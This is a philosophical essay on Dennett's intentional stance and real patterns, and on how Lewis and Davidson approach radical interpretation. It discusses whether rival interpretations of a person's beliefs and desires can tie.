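Dennett's test relies on the most predictive interpretation, so it gives no single answer if two incompatible interpretations predict equally well. Suppose no behaviour distinguished the ordinary umbrella man from the one who thinks rain half as likely but minds getting wet twice as much. An instrumentalist would use whichever description was handier, because on this view attributions of belief and desire are tools for prediction and describe no further facts. Someone who takes beliefs to be inner states would insist that one description is true. Dennett started out close to instrumentalism and spent twenty years working out a position between the two.

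Interpretations can tie by predicting exactly the same behaviour, or by predicting different behaviour and being right equally often. Dennett's later work is mostly about the second kind of tie.

### The case for instrumentalism

The best argument for instrumentalism comes from W. V. Quine (1908–2000), who taught Dennett at Harvard. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and finds that people say yes when asked "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit is present. But they would say yes on the same occasions if the word applied to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

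The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but first he has to translate the words for "same" and "one". A rival who takes "gavagai" to refer to rabbit parts can translate the linguist's "is the same as" as "belongs together with". With enough such adjustments, each could write a translation manual that fits everything the speakers are disposed to say, although the manuals disagree about what many sentences mean.

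Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, not merely underdetermined by the evidence. This conclusion depends on his assumption that speakers' dispositions are all that a translator could be right or wrong about. If he is right, the indeterminacy extends to belief. Someone who sincerely says that there is a gavagai in the grass believes what his sentence means. So if there is no fact about whether the sentence is about a rabbit or rabbit parts, there is also no fact about which he believes is there.

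Quine still thought we could not manage in practice without talking about beliefs. He called such talk dramatic because, to report what someone believes, we imagine ourselves in his state of mind and say what we would say there, much as an actor speaks a part. We have no rule for how much of our own outlook to keep. Suppose a medieval farmer hurries to get his hay in as the sky darkens. One historian may say that he expected a storm, and another that he expected God to send one. Both reports may be good ones for different audiences. Quine thought a strict description of the world would mention only the farmer's physical constitution and behaviour.

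Dennett's early work largely takes this attitude. His 1971 definition of an intentional system left open whether such systems really have beliefs and desires. Dennett wrote that someone playing chess against a computer will predict the same moves whether he calls the things he attributes to it beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots".

Some economists treat utility in the same way. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued in 1948 that people choosing among risks behave as if they knew the odds and calculated expected utilities. They compared such people to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he knew the formulas for the angles and speeds, though he may never have learned them. On this reading, saying that getting caught in the rain is worth −10 to the umbrella man only summarises what he would choose. If a different set of credences and utilities gives the same choices,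 an economist can use either set and has no reason to ask which the man really has.

Instrumentalism deals with ties easily, since two tools can be equally good, but it is less convincing about why the tools work. We can predict the billiard player's shots from the formulas because years of practice have made them depend on the angles in roughly the way the formulas describe. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives the example of a sailor off the coast of Maine, who does better with a current nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the hazards are. He adds that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but never by betting on them. We predict one another from beliefs and desires far better than astrologers predict anyone, so our descriptions of what people believe must be getting something right, though it doesn't follow that there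 is a separate inner state for each belief.

### Beliefs and centres of gravity

Dennett accepted the label "instrumentalist" for some years. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), he recalls that he did so in a cooperative spirit when the philosopher Ned Block suggested it, and that he regretted it. Traditional instrumentalists deny that electrons are any more real than the Equator, and people who knew an argument against that view assumed it also refuted Dennett's.

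Dennett withdrew the label "instrumentalist" in "Instrumentalism Reconsidered", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett called his use of the term "a tactical error" and said he had always been a sort of realist. Some instrumentalists hold that a theory's statements are useful falsehoods, and others that they are neither true nor false. Dennett rejected both views and held that people really have beliefs, in the way that they really have centres of gravity.

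A centre of gravity is a point, not a piece of matter. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in its middle. Yet it is a fact about a loaded lorry that its centre of gravity is high, and the driver needs to allow for this on bends.

Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity drew objections from opposite directions. Peter Smith said it is strictly false that the earth and moon attract each other as two points, and that this is a good approximation to a truth we can state more accurately. Dennett does not think beliefs are approximations of that kind. Fred Dretske replied that centres of gravity are perfectly real, provided we are clear about what they are. Dennett thought the two criticisms roughly cancelled out. He also defined his "lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre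 of gravity, but no science has any use for it. Dennett takes centres of gravity seriously because they help us describe real forces.

The comparison with centres of gravity is a good answer to anyone who thinks that beliefs must be either physical objects in the brain or fictions. It doesn't help with tied interpretations, because an object has exactly one centre of gravity, and two engineers who calculate different points can't both be right. If beliefs are abstract objects that people can correctly identify in two incompatible ways, they differ from centres of gravity in this respect.

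### Ties and ciphers

*True Believers* contains Dennett's first clear statement about ties. He begins with people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves. Dennett thinks we can't say exactly what they believe, much as an engineer can't draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. On his mild realism, there is no fact about exactly which beliefs they have, but it is an objective fact that the intentional stance gives no clear answer in their case, and there are objective reasons why. A stronger realist would say that they have particular beliefs that the stance doesn't reveal.

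He says the same about rival interpretations. Two schemes for interpreting someone might be about equally good, and better than any others we could devise, and whether they are doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. Similarly, a photograph can show that two horses finished in a dead heat, even though there is no fact about which of them won.

McCarthy's comparison with ciphers helps to explain why radically different interpretations of a person should rarely tie. In a very simple cipher, the sender moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The message ULYHU then means "river" if she moved the letters three places and "arena" if she moved them twenty. If the message continues as ULYHU EDQN, moving the letters back three places gives "river bank", but moving them back twenty gives "arena kjwt". A cipher that uses a scrambled alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but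 Claude Shannon calculated in the 1940s that around thirty letters of ordinary English are usually enough to leave only one solution.

A person's life is a very long text by this standard. A strange interpretation that fits one outing with an umbrella usually doesn't fit the next one unless we add another special assumption. But the comparison has two limits.

First, more text rules out only solutions that are not systematically related. Suppose a coded message gives directions for a walk, and we know that two of the code words mean "left" and "right" but not which is which. Swapping them gives directions for the mirror image of the walk, which make equally good sense however many turns the message lists. A different kind of sentence would settle the matter, such as one about the hand most people write with. Likewise, the man with half the credence and double the dislike is systematically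 related to the ordinary man, so watching him on more mornings would not distinguish them. Offering him bets might, though decision theory also has cases that bets do not settle.

The other limit is that a coded message has a sender, so even if two solutions tied for ever, one of them could still be what she wrote. An interpreter of behaviour can't appeal to a fact like this unless he already accepts that beliefs are inner states with definite contents.

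In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy was content to leave some questions about belief unanswered. He argued that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories. If someone insists on applying them in every possible state of the world, we have to improvise, because our ordinary understanding doesn't fix a single way to extend them. He also thought Dennett's defence of these concepts was perhaps too pragmatic, and wanted more analysis of how a physical system represents beliefs.

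### Patterns in noisy data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to say exactly what it takes for a pattern to exist. He started with six small pictures, or frames. A computer program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, a pattern Dennett called bar code. The program also added random noise, at a different level in most of the frames. The table below gives Dennett's noise levels. The last column uses a standard formula from information theory, by which describing noise at a rate *q* takes −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*) bits per dot.

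| Frame | Noise | Dots with the wrong colour, out of 900 | Bits needed to specify which dots are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | about 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | about 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | about 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | about 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

The bars are almost perfect in D, while F looks like pure noise. Listing the colour of every dot is enough to send any frame exactly, and it takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions makes the message much shorter for D, but longer for F.

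Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett defines a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. Data therefore contain a real pattern if there is a description of them more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Naming a frame F and sending only that letter does not get around this requirement, because a system with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long.

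The saving depends on how we record the exceptions. It takes ten bits to pick out one dot among 900, so a simple list of the ninety exceptions in B would be as long as the full list of dots. With an efficient code, the bars still shorten the description of E, but by less than a tenth. A pattern can therefore be real in Dennett's sense while accounting for very little of the data.

Dennett did not require that anyone be able to see a pattern for it to be real. If we printed frame B as a string of hexadecimal digits, almost nobody would notice the bars, though the data would be the same. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but are much worse at remembering randomly placed pieces. Dennett also wrote that a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise, and John Haugeland accused him of wavering between two definitions. Dennett replied that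 some possible observer could recognise any series that isn't random, even if that observer had to be the whole universe. This makes the definitions agree, but if the observer can be as capable as the universe, requiring one places no limit on which patterns count.

The frames are static, so Dennett turned next to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and any other cell goes off. That rule is the whole physics of the grid. Yet some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider", for example, is a group of five cells that changes shape as it moves diagonally across the grid. One could in principle use such groups to build a universal computer that could play chess. A self-reproducing version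 would need about 10¹³ cells, and a screen showing it at one millimetre per cell would be three kilometres across.

We could predict this machine perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If we realised it was playing chess, we could instead work out White's best move and predict which configuration of cells would appear next. We would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray glider might crash into it. Dennett gives the same answer to Nozick's Martians, except that here the complete physics fits into one sentence. Someone who knew only that rule would miss a regularity that makes prediction far easier.

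Dennett denied that this left beliefs without causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Knowing what passers-by will take the sign to mean helps us predict the size of the crowd more than knowing the sign's colour or typeface does. He concluded that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power.

Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argued that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to account for our realist intuitions about the mind. The objection has force when two interpretations are tied. A description only has to be shorter than the raw data to meet Dennett's standard, so two rival descriptions can easily both meet it, and the standard doesn't settle which is better.

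Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter standard, which measures how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can interpret it that way. Millhouse worries that people see patterns too readily, and gives the example of researchers who scanned the brain of a dead salmon. His standard should count against an interpretation of the umbrella man that needs a new excuse for every outing, because each excuse would lengthen the program. It would count little against the interpretation with half the credence and double the dislike, because a program for the ordinary interpretation could produce that one by halving one number and doubling another.

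### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett used two gamblers, Jones and Brown, to explain how different patterns can be real in the same data. They bet on successive dots in a series like frame E. Jones expects plain bar code and accepts being wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his calculations take much longer. If each bet is for a pound at even odds, Jones makes 34p a bet on average and Brown makes 90p. Jones will still come out ahead if he can place three bets while Brown is working out one. Dennett has Jones argue that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

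Brown's pattern is Jones's with more detail, so they have nothing to disagree about yet. They do disagree when they interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations have the same general shape but differ over particular beliefs and desires. To describe such rival interpretations of one person, Dennett adapts an image Quine used for people who speak the same language. In it, different bushes trimmed into identical elephants still have different twigs inside.

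In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Dennett thinks that Jones is entitled to treat her death as noise, though it is natural to think that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Both men have always expected to be wrong sometimes, and Jones would be explaining his error just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

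Suppose Brown and Jones each make a thousand predictions. They agree and are right 850 times, and agree and are wrong 50 times. They disagree on the other 100, where Brown is right 40 times, Jones is right 40 times, and neither is right 20 times. They therefore tie, with 890 correct predictions each. Dennett adds that there may be no pattern in who wins, so that neither man can use his defeats to improve his interpretation. If so, he says, there could be no deeper fact that made one interpretation the description of Ella's real beliefs. This goes further than Davidson, who thought that rival interpretations differ only as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do.

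One might reply that the evidence must have favoured Brown in Ella's last few seconds. Dennett agrees, and allows that someone who had studied her brain closely enough might have predicted the outcome earlier. But that person would have been using the design or physical stance. Jones and Brown had both chosen to ignore such details to make prediction easier.

Dennett also denies that every interpretation can be saved by treating its failures as noise. Someone might insist that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil and so did not believe the gun was loaded, but they would then need another story about why she made that mistake. An interpretation that keeps needing such additions is simply wrong. Ella's case is consistent with Dennett's earlier claim that ties are practically negligible for human beings, because that claim was about radically different interpretations, and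 Jones and Brown agree about most of what Ella thinks.

The example is less decisive than Dennett suggests, because the scores are equal only if every prediction counts the same. Most people would give up many correct predictions about dinner to be right about a suicide, and if we weight the predictions by importance, Brown may be well ahead. If Dennett answers that importance depends on our interests, then which interpretation is best also depends on them, and he has to explain which interests count before he can say that the two men have tied.

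A third interpreter could also learn from both Brown and Jones. In the figures above, their predictions are right about 94 per cent of the time when they agree, but each is right only 40 per cent of the time when they disagree. The third interpreter could beat both by betting heavily when they agree and lightly when they don't. Her interpretation would probably be that Ella was undecided about the things on which Brown and Jones disagreed. It would take more work than either of theirs, and Dennett allows interpreters to prefer an easier method. But if the best interpretation is the most predictive one, hers is the best, and it implies that Ella had no settled intention for Brown to discover or Jones to miss. This is close to Dennett's conclusion, though the third interpreter reaches it by finding a better interpretation than the two that tied.

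In some ties, both interpretations yield the same predictions, so a third person could not improve on them by combining them. Dennett mentions two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks there is no fact about which program it is really running. The same kind of tie arises with the thermostat, which can be interpreted as wanting 20 degrees, or as wanting 22 and always misreading the temperature.

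### Fodor and Lepore's objection

In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore doubt that an appeal to interpreters could make beliefs any less factual. They consider the view that when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", he means roughly that John is in the state that would normally cause Smith to say "it's raining". Philosophers usually take belief to relate a believer, a mental state and a proposition, and this view adds an interpreter. But John either is or isn't in that state, and if he is, what Smith said is straightforwardly true.

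They expect their opponent to answer that there is no fact about whether John's state is of the same type as Smith's. They reply that this changes his argument. If there is no fact about whether two people are in the same type of state, then belief reports are not fully factual, but this has nothing to do with whether they are relative to an interpreter.

Fodor and Lepore are right that a claim can be relative and still factual. Whether a tree is to the left of a church depends on where we are standing, but it is still a fact. In the same way, it can be true on Brown's scheme that Ella intends to kill herself and true on Jones's that she does not. Dennett's best reply is to accept this and base the indeterminacy only on the tie between the schemes. If Brown's scheme were clearly more predictive than every other, there would be a fact about what Ella intended, even though we need an interpreter's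 concepts to state it. If his scheme and Jones's tie, there are still facts about what each attributes to her and how well each predicts. But if we ask what she intends without specifying a scheme, nothing makes one scheme's answer right rather than the other's. This reply succeeds only if nothing outside the two schemes favours one of them, and Fodor would expect something in Ella's head to do so.

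Their other complaint about interpreters does not affect Dennett. A three-year-old who hears his father talking about philosophy may think his father has beliefs that the child couldn't express. This would make no sense if people could only have beliefs that their interpreters could put into words. On Dennett's test, though, the best interpretation need not be one that the child, or anybody else, has thought of.

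Fodor and Lepore also take interpretationists to hold that, strictly speaking, we have no beliefs and desires, and they point out that what a creature doesn't have can hardly help it survive. Dennett answers that the same reasoning would prove that a low centre of gravity can't stop a sailing boat from capsizing. He objects to having to say either that beliefs are inner things or that they don't exist.

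The disagreement over what might break a tie is harder to resolve. Fodor and Lepore think we could often discover a person's beliefs one at a time. They say attributing beliefs would still be useful if people who believed *p* and believed that *p* implies *q* believed *q* only 87 per cent of the time. Dennett replies by imagining a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire on which some people mark *p* and "if *p* then *q*" true but *q* false. He asks what better evidence there could be that they had misunderstood the sentences. So we can't establish that they hold the first two beliefs without also considering whether they draw the conclusion.

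Fodor might propose to look for the sentences in people's brains. Dennett answers that we would have to translate them and know that they were a person's beliefs, not just sentences he had memorised, and that we could do neither without assuming he was fairly rational. So evidence from the brain needs interpreting too, but it could still fit some interpretations better than others, just as a diary that needs translating is still evidence of what its author thought. If two interpretations fit everything a person was disposed to do equally well, but only one also made sense of what went on in his brain, we would have a good reason to prefer that one.

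## Lewis and Davidson on finding the one correct interpretation

Interpretationism is the view that having a belief or desire consists in being correctly interpreted as having it. Whether this makes belief a matter of opinion depends on what makes an interpretation correct. If the facts about a person, together with general constraints on interpretation, allow only one interpretation, then what that person believes is a matter of fact. The American philosophers David Lewis (1941–2001) and Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave the best-known accounts of how the facts and constraints might single out one interpretation.

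### Lewis's problem

*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) poses the problem of working out, from the physical facts about a man called Karl, what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. We are to suppose that at the start we know nothing about his mind or his language, but everything about him as a physical system, including how every particle in him moves, what light and sound reach him, his whole physical history and what he would have done in other circumstances.

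Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it the case that Karl believes one thing rather than another. Nobody will ever know all the physical facts about Karl, and Lewis imagined an investigator who does only to make this question vivid, not to advise anthropologists. He assumed that the physical facts settle Karl's attitudes as far as anything does. On this assumption, two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed, and anything the physical facts left open would be indeterminate for both.

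Lewis took his constraints from common sense. We all know roughly how people's beliefs and desires depend on what they have seen and affect what they do and say. Philosophers call this knowledge folk psychology. On Lewis's account, an interpretation of Karl is correct if it makes him more or less conform to folk psychology. Lewis listed six principles and allowed that he might have missed some. Two of them, charity and rationalisation, do most to settle Karl's beliefs and desires, and the other four mainly concern his language.

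### Charity and rationalisation

Under the principle of charity, we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. Lewis meant "ought" by our standards, since we can hardly go by standards that we don't hold. A crude version of the principle would give Karl our own beliefs and desires. Lewis's improved version allows for Karl's different life. It requires that some single way of learning from experience would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we attribute to him. It also requires that some single set of basic values would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly the desires we attribute to Karl given his beliefs.

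Some philosophers use "charity" more narrowly, for interpreting a person so that their beliefs are as true as possible, and use "humanity" for making those beliefs as intelligible as possible. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, credits this distinction to Simon Blackburn. Suppose a newspaper misprints the forecast and Karl reads that it will rain on a day that turns out dry. Charity in the narrow sense favours saying that he expects a dry day, whereas humanity favours saying that he expects rain, because any of us would after reading the same page. Lewis's improved principle gives the same answer as humanity here.

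The rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis stated it in terms of expected utility. Given the credences and utilities we attribute to Karl, no other way he might have behaved at a given moment should have had higher expected utility than what he did. Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bodily movement. The path of Karl's fingers across a piece of paper is behaviour in this sense, but signing a cheque is not, because describing him as signing a cheque already attributes an intention to him.

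Suppose Karl carries the umbrella out of the house. We can't tell from rationalisation alone whether he is the ordinary man or the lover of shade, who expects sunshine, because each option, taking the umbrella or leaving it, has the same expected utility for both men. But Karl has heard a forecast of rain and seen dark clouds. If he formed his beliefs from his experience in any way that could have produced ours from our own, he wouldn't confidently expect sunshine, so the principle of charity supports the ordinary explanation.

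Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues from Lewis's later papers and letters that the correct interpretation of Karl depends partly on how he would have behaved if his evidence had been different. Applying one principle only to his actual evidence and the other only to his actual behaviour, then choosing the best compromise, leaves this out. For example, Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one and so never runs away from one, because part of being afraid of clowns is that he would run away if he did.

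In another 1983 paper, Lewis gave a simplified rule that takes this into account. Credences and utilities fit Karl only if, whatever evidence he might receive, he would do what has the highest expected utility after those credences are updated on that evidence. Suppose the ordinary man and the lover of shade both start with a credence of 0.5 in rain and know that forecasts are right nine times out of ten.

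| | After a forecast of rain | After a forecast of sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary man | Taking it −0.2, leaving it −9: he takes it | Taking it −1.8, leaving it −1: he leaves it |
| Lover of shade | Taking it −1.8, leaving it −1: he leaves it | Taking it −0.2, leaving it −9: he takes it |

If Karl would take the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leave it after a forecast of sunshine, he can't be the lover of shade unless he believes the opposite of every forecast.

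The man who gives rain half the usual odds and minds getting wet twice as much is harder to exclude. If he starts at odds of 1 to 2 and the ordinary man starts at 1 to 1, a forecast of rain multiplies both men's odds by nine, so his are still half the ordinary man's. The two men would therefore make the same choice about the umbrella after any forecast. Lewis expected many cases like this, in which more than one interpretation remains. He thought we also need limits on which basic desires people can have, which hypotheses they find plausible before they have any evidence, and what sorts of thing they can have beliefs about. Elliott calls these limits principles of humanity. Lewis thought, for example, that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible.

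These limits help us interpret the man with half the odds. Suppose he has followed the forecasts for thirty years. If he learns from the record as we do, his odds will rise to match the ordinary man's, and because he minds the rain more, he will start taking his umbrella on mornings when the ordinary man leaves his at home. If his odds never rise, he has learned nothing from thirty years of weather, although people normally learn from such experience.

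Elliott also rejects the common view that Lewis wanted to make Karl as rational as possible. Folk psychology leads us to expect that people will forget things and cut corners, so an interpretation on which Karl never made a slip in arithmetic would fit it worse than one on which he sometimes did. Most of Stich's examples of people who reason badly therefore don't count against Lewis.

### Defining the mental terms together

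Geach and Chisholm had shown that attempts to define belief in terms of behaviour keep having to mention desire or further beliefs. Lewis's solution was to define all the mental terms at once, using a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap. To see how it works, suppose folk psychology consisted of just these sentences:

- A forecast of rain normally causes people to expect rain.
- Shivering in wet clothes normally causes people to want to stay dry.
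- Expecting rain and wanting to stay dry together normally cause people to take an umbrella, but neither does so alone.

We now replace each mental term with a variable and say that some states fit the pattern. There are states *x* and *y* such that a forecast of rain normally causes *x*, shivering in wet clothes normally causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together, but neither alone, normally cause people to take an umbrella. This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, and it doesn't mention beliefs or desires. The Carnap sentence, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, adds that if exactly one set of states fits the pattern, the mental terms name those states. Here, *x* would be expecting rain and *y* would be wanting to stay dry. An investigator who found a pair of brain states that fitted could conclude, without first identifying any desires, that anyone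 in the first state expects rain.

We need the first two sentences to tell the belief from the desire. If we had only the third, we could swap *x* and *y* without changing anything.

We can account for Johnson's penance by adding a third state, *z*, which together with *x* makes people stand outside bareheaded. If Johnson was in *x* and *z* but not *y*, he expected rain, even though he did the opposite of what the gardener or the umbrella man would do. The definition of expecting rain no longer needs an exception for him, because it describes what the state does when combined with each of several others.

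The same method answers another charge of circularity. Some critics think Lewis had to establish what Karl sees before he could apply charity, although what people see can depend on what they expect. Elliott replies that Lewis meant to define experiences along with beliefs, desires and intentions. A state that round objects normally cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also normally makes people believe that something round is in front of them.

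The real theory would be enormous, and Lewis never tried to write it out. He thought mental terms name whichever states come closest to fitting the theory, provided they come close enough. He insisted that it contain only common sense, because adding laboratory discoveries would change the subject. He counted decision theory as systematized common sense. That is plausible for the rule that people do what they think will get them what they want, but less so for exact credences, which Lewis himself thought unrealistic.

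### Karl and others of his kind

These definitions depend on what a state *normally* causes. In his postscripts to the paper in *Philosophical Papers* (Lewis, 1983), Lewis said he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He said we should look for a scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states in everyone of Karl's kind, at all times, and in some of the people they might have been. The best scheme is the one that fits the constraints best overall, and Karl has whatever attitudes it assigns to the states he is in.

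Lewis compared Karl to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In calculators of this model, being in a certain hardware state is having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state does in the machine. One calculator leaves the factory defective, and the state does something different in it. Lewis thought we would still rightly say that this calculator has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, even though we would have no reason to connect the state with the number if we had only that machine.

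Suppose there is a brain state that forecasts of rain produce in nearly everyone, and that leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. Karl is in this state and wants to stay dry, but because of an old injury the state makes him leave his umbrella at home. Judging by his behaviour alone, we would say that he expects a dry day, but he expects rain according to the best scheme for human beings. Patients with locked-in syndrome can likewise have beliefs, because they are in brain states that lead other people to act. Dennett could also say that Karl's injury is a malfunction and switch to the design stance, but Lewis has a more direct explanation of why Karl still has the belief.

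On this view, what Karl believes depends partly on other people, which Lewis admitted was counterintuitive. He replied that the state itself is in Karl, and that only its being an expectation of rain depends on the role it plays in others. Cases like Karl's also have to be rare, because a state that didn't play that role in most people would no longer be an expectation of rain.

A more serious difficulty is that people's brains may be much less alike than calculators of the same model. If the expectation of rain takes a different physical form in each of us, Karl's state may not occur in anyone else. Lewis conceded that Karl's kind might then include only Karl himself and versions of him that might have existed. A scheme could still correct for Karl's injury if it were based on what he would have done without it, but not if it were based on other people.

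Lewis called himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires" and came to think his 1974 paper was too behaviouristic. Elliott therefore doubts that Lewis was an interpretationist in the usual sense. Lewis held that we use contents such as *it will rain* to label inner states according to what they do, much as we use numbers to label temperatures. This makes him a kind of internal-state realist, although he left open whether each belief is a separate state or whether only the whole system of beliefs and desires counts as one.

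### Davidson's method

Lewis's four other principles connect Karl's attitudes to his language. Suppose we want to say that "Es regnet" means in Karl's language that it is raining.

- Truthfulness: Karl should generally want to say "Es regnet" only when it is raining, and should believe that it is raining when others say it.
- Generativity: this meaning should follow from a finite set of rules for his whole language, preferably simple ones.
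- Manifestation: unless he has a reason to deceive people, the sentences he is disposed to say should normally express what he believes.
- The triangle principle: he should believe what "Es regnet" expresses exactly as strongly as he believes that it is raining.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then to assign meanings to his words. Davidson started from speech. Whether people accept a sentence depends both on what it means and on what they believe, so an interpreter who knows neither has to work out both together. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Davidson compared this to decision theory, where a choice depends on both credence and utility.

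In its early form, Davidson's method begins with the sentences a speaker holds true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes an interpreter who notices that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. She assumes, by charity, that he is right about the weather, and concludes that the sentence means that it is raining. She then has to check this conclusion against other sentences containing the same words. Checking other sentences also lets her reject the suggestion that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Both sides of that suggestion are true, since snow is white and grass is green, but people use "Schnee" when there is snow about, not grass.

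Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, and the interpreter can't learn from it what the speaker desires. Davidson later argued that desire is the most basic attitude in interpretation, as Marcia Cavell notes in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004). In the later version of his method, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe, the interpreter first finds out which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, without knowing what either means. Davidson used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory to get from preferences to credences. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a trivial truth such as "it will rain or it won't" is the average of the values of its two possibilities, weighted by the speaker's credence in each, and we can set it at 0. Suppose a sentence *s* has a value of −8 for Karl and its negation has a value of 2. If *c* is his credence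 in *s*, then −8*c* + 2(1 − *c*) = 0, so *c* is 0.2. If his credence in *s* rises to nearly 1 whenever water starts falling from the sky, an interpreter following the principle of charity has reason to take *s* to mean that it is raining.

The interpreter has to recognise negation before she can do this calculation. Davidson proposed that she look for the expression meaning "not both", from which she can define all the other logical connectives. For example, "not both *s* and *s*" is equivalent to "not *s*". Karl values the trivial truth at an average of the values he gives *s* and its negation, so he can't prefer both *s* and its negation to the trivial truth. This limits which expressions could mean "not both".

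She also needs the numbers −8 and 2, but Karl's preferences only rank sentences. Davidson relied on a representation theorem to supply the numbers. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the existing theorems don't determine what someone believes, don't apply to ordinary people, or require information the interpreter couldn't have. They are also puzzled about how she could tell whether Karl picks a sentence because he thinks it is true or because he wants it to be true.

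Inferring preferences from choices is hard even without the problem of language. In one of Elliott's examples, Karl is cycling towards someone who is on the wrong side of the path. He would most like to change lanes, next to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least of all to stop. Yet if he couldn't change lanes, he might stop, because on discovering that he couldn't, he might infer that the other cyclist couldn't either. His choice would then reflect a new belief and not the preference he has now. Lewis's approach can allow for this because it considers what Karl would do after learning different things.

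Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on what people say, and that the problem Davidson set himself might have many solutions even if the full problem had only one. This criticism applies best to Davidson's early method, because his later method starts from preferences and so takes desire and choice into account. But those preferences are between sentences, so the later method is little help in interpreting someone who has desires but no language.

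### What an ideal interpreter could know

Davidson wrote that there is nothing more to learn about a speaker's beliefs than what a fully informed interpreter could learn. Byrne thinks Davidson and Dennett both held that someone believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter would attribute that belief to him. The interpreter's information can't include the beliefs themselves, or the claim would be trivial. Byrne's version of Dennett's interpreter uses the same methods as the rest of us, but has perfect attention and memory and as many cameras as she likes. Davidson's interpreter works like a scientist who has arrived in a completely unfamiliar country.

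Byrne imagines that you are walking through a forest, thinking about philosophy, and glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You briefly believe there is a rabbit ahead, show no sign of having seen it, and forget it before the end of the walk. An interpreter who watched your every movement would have seen the same thing if you had not noticed the rabbit. But you did have the belief, and if you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, you would have mentioned it. To discover your belief, the interpreter would have to know what you would have done, and she may not be able to learn that from watching what you actually did.

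In another example, someone believes on excellent evidence that nobody is watching him, and would notice if anybody were. An interpreter who has to observe him can't discover this belief, because he would lose it if she tried. Language is also a problem for Dennett's interpreter. If she were moved to China, she couldn't be sure of learning Chinese by everyday methods, and we can't assume she already knows Chinese without giving her some of the speakers' beliefs from the start.

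These are good objections to the claim that people have only the beliefs that an observer could discover. They leave open whether all of a person's dispositions together settle what he believes, and Byrne says he isn't arguing against that. Dennett can reply that his test is about the most predictive interpretation, even if nobody has ever thought of it. But then the interpreter plays no part in the account, and the question is how the facts make one interpretation better than the others. Lewis was asking that question, so Byrne does not count him among the philosophers he is criticising.

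### How much indeterminacy remains

Lewis and Davidson both accepted that the reference of individual words may be indeterminate. In one of Davidson's examples, we could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, as long as we also took "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true, and if we made similar changes throughout the language, so would every other sentence that was true before.

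Lewis also expected some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits all the constraints perfectly and several compromises are equally good. He suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be like this. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still assign someone different beliefs or desires, or assign his sentences different truth conditions. If anyone proved that the constraints found so far allowed this, he said, it would show we had not yet found them all.

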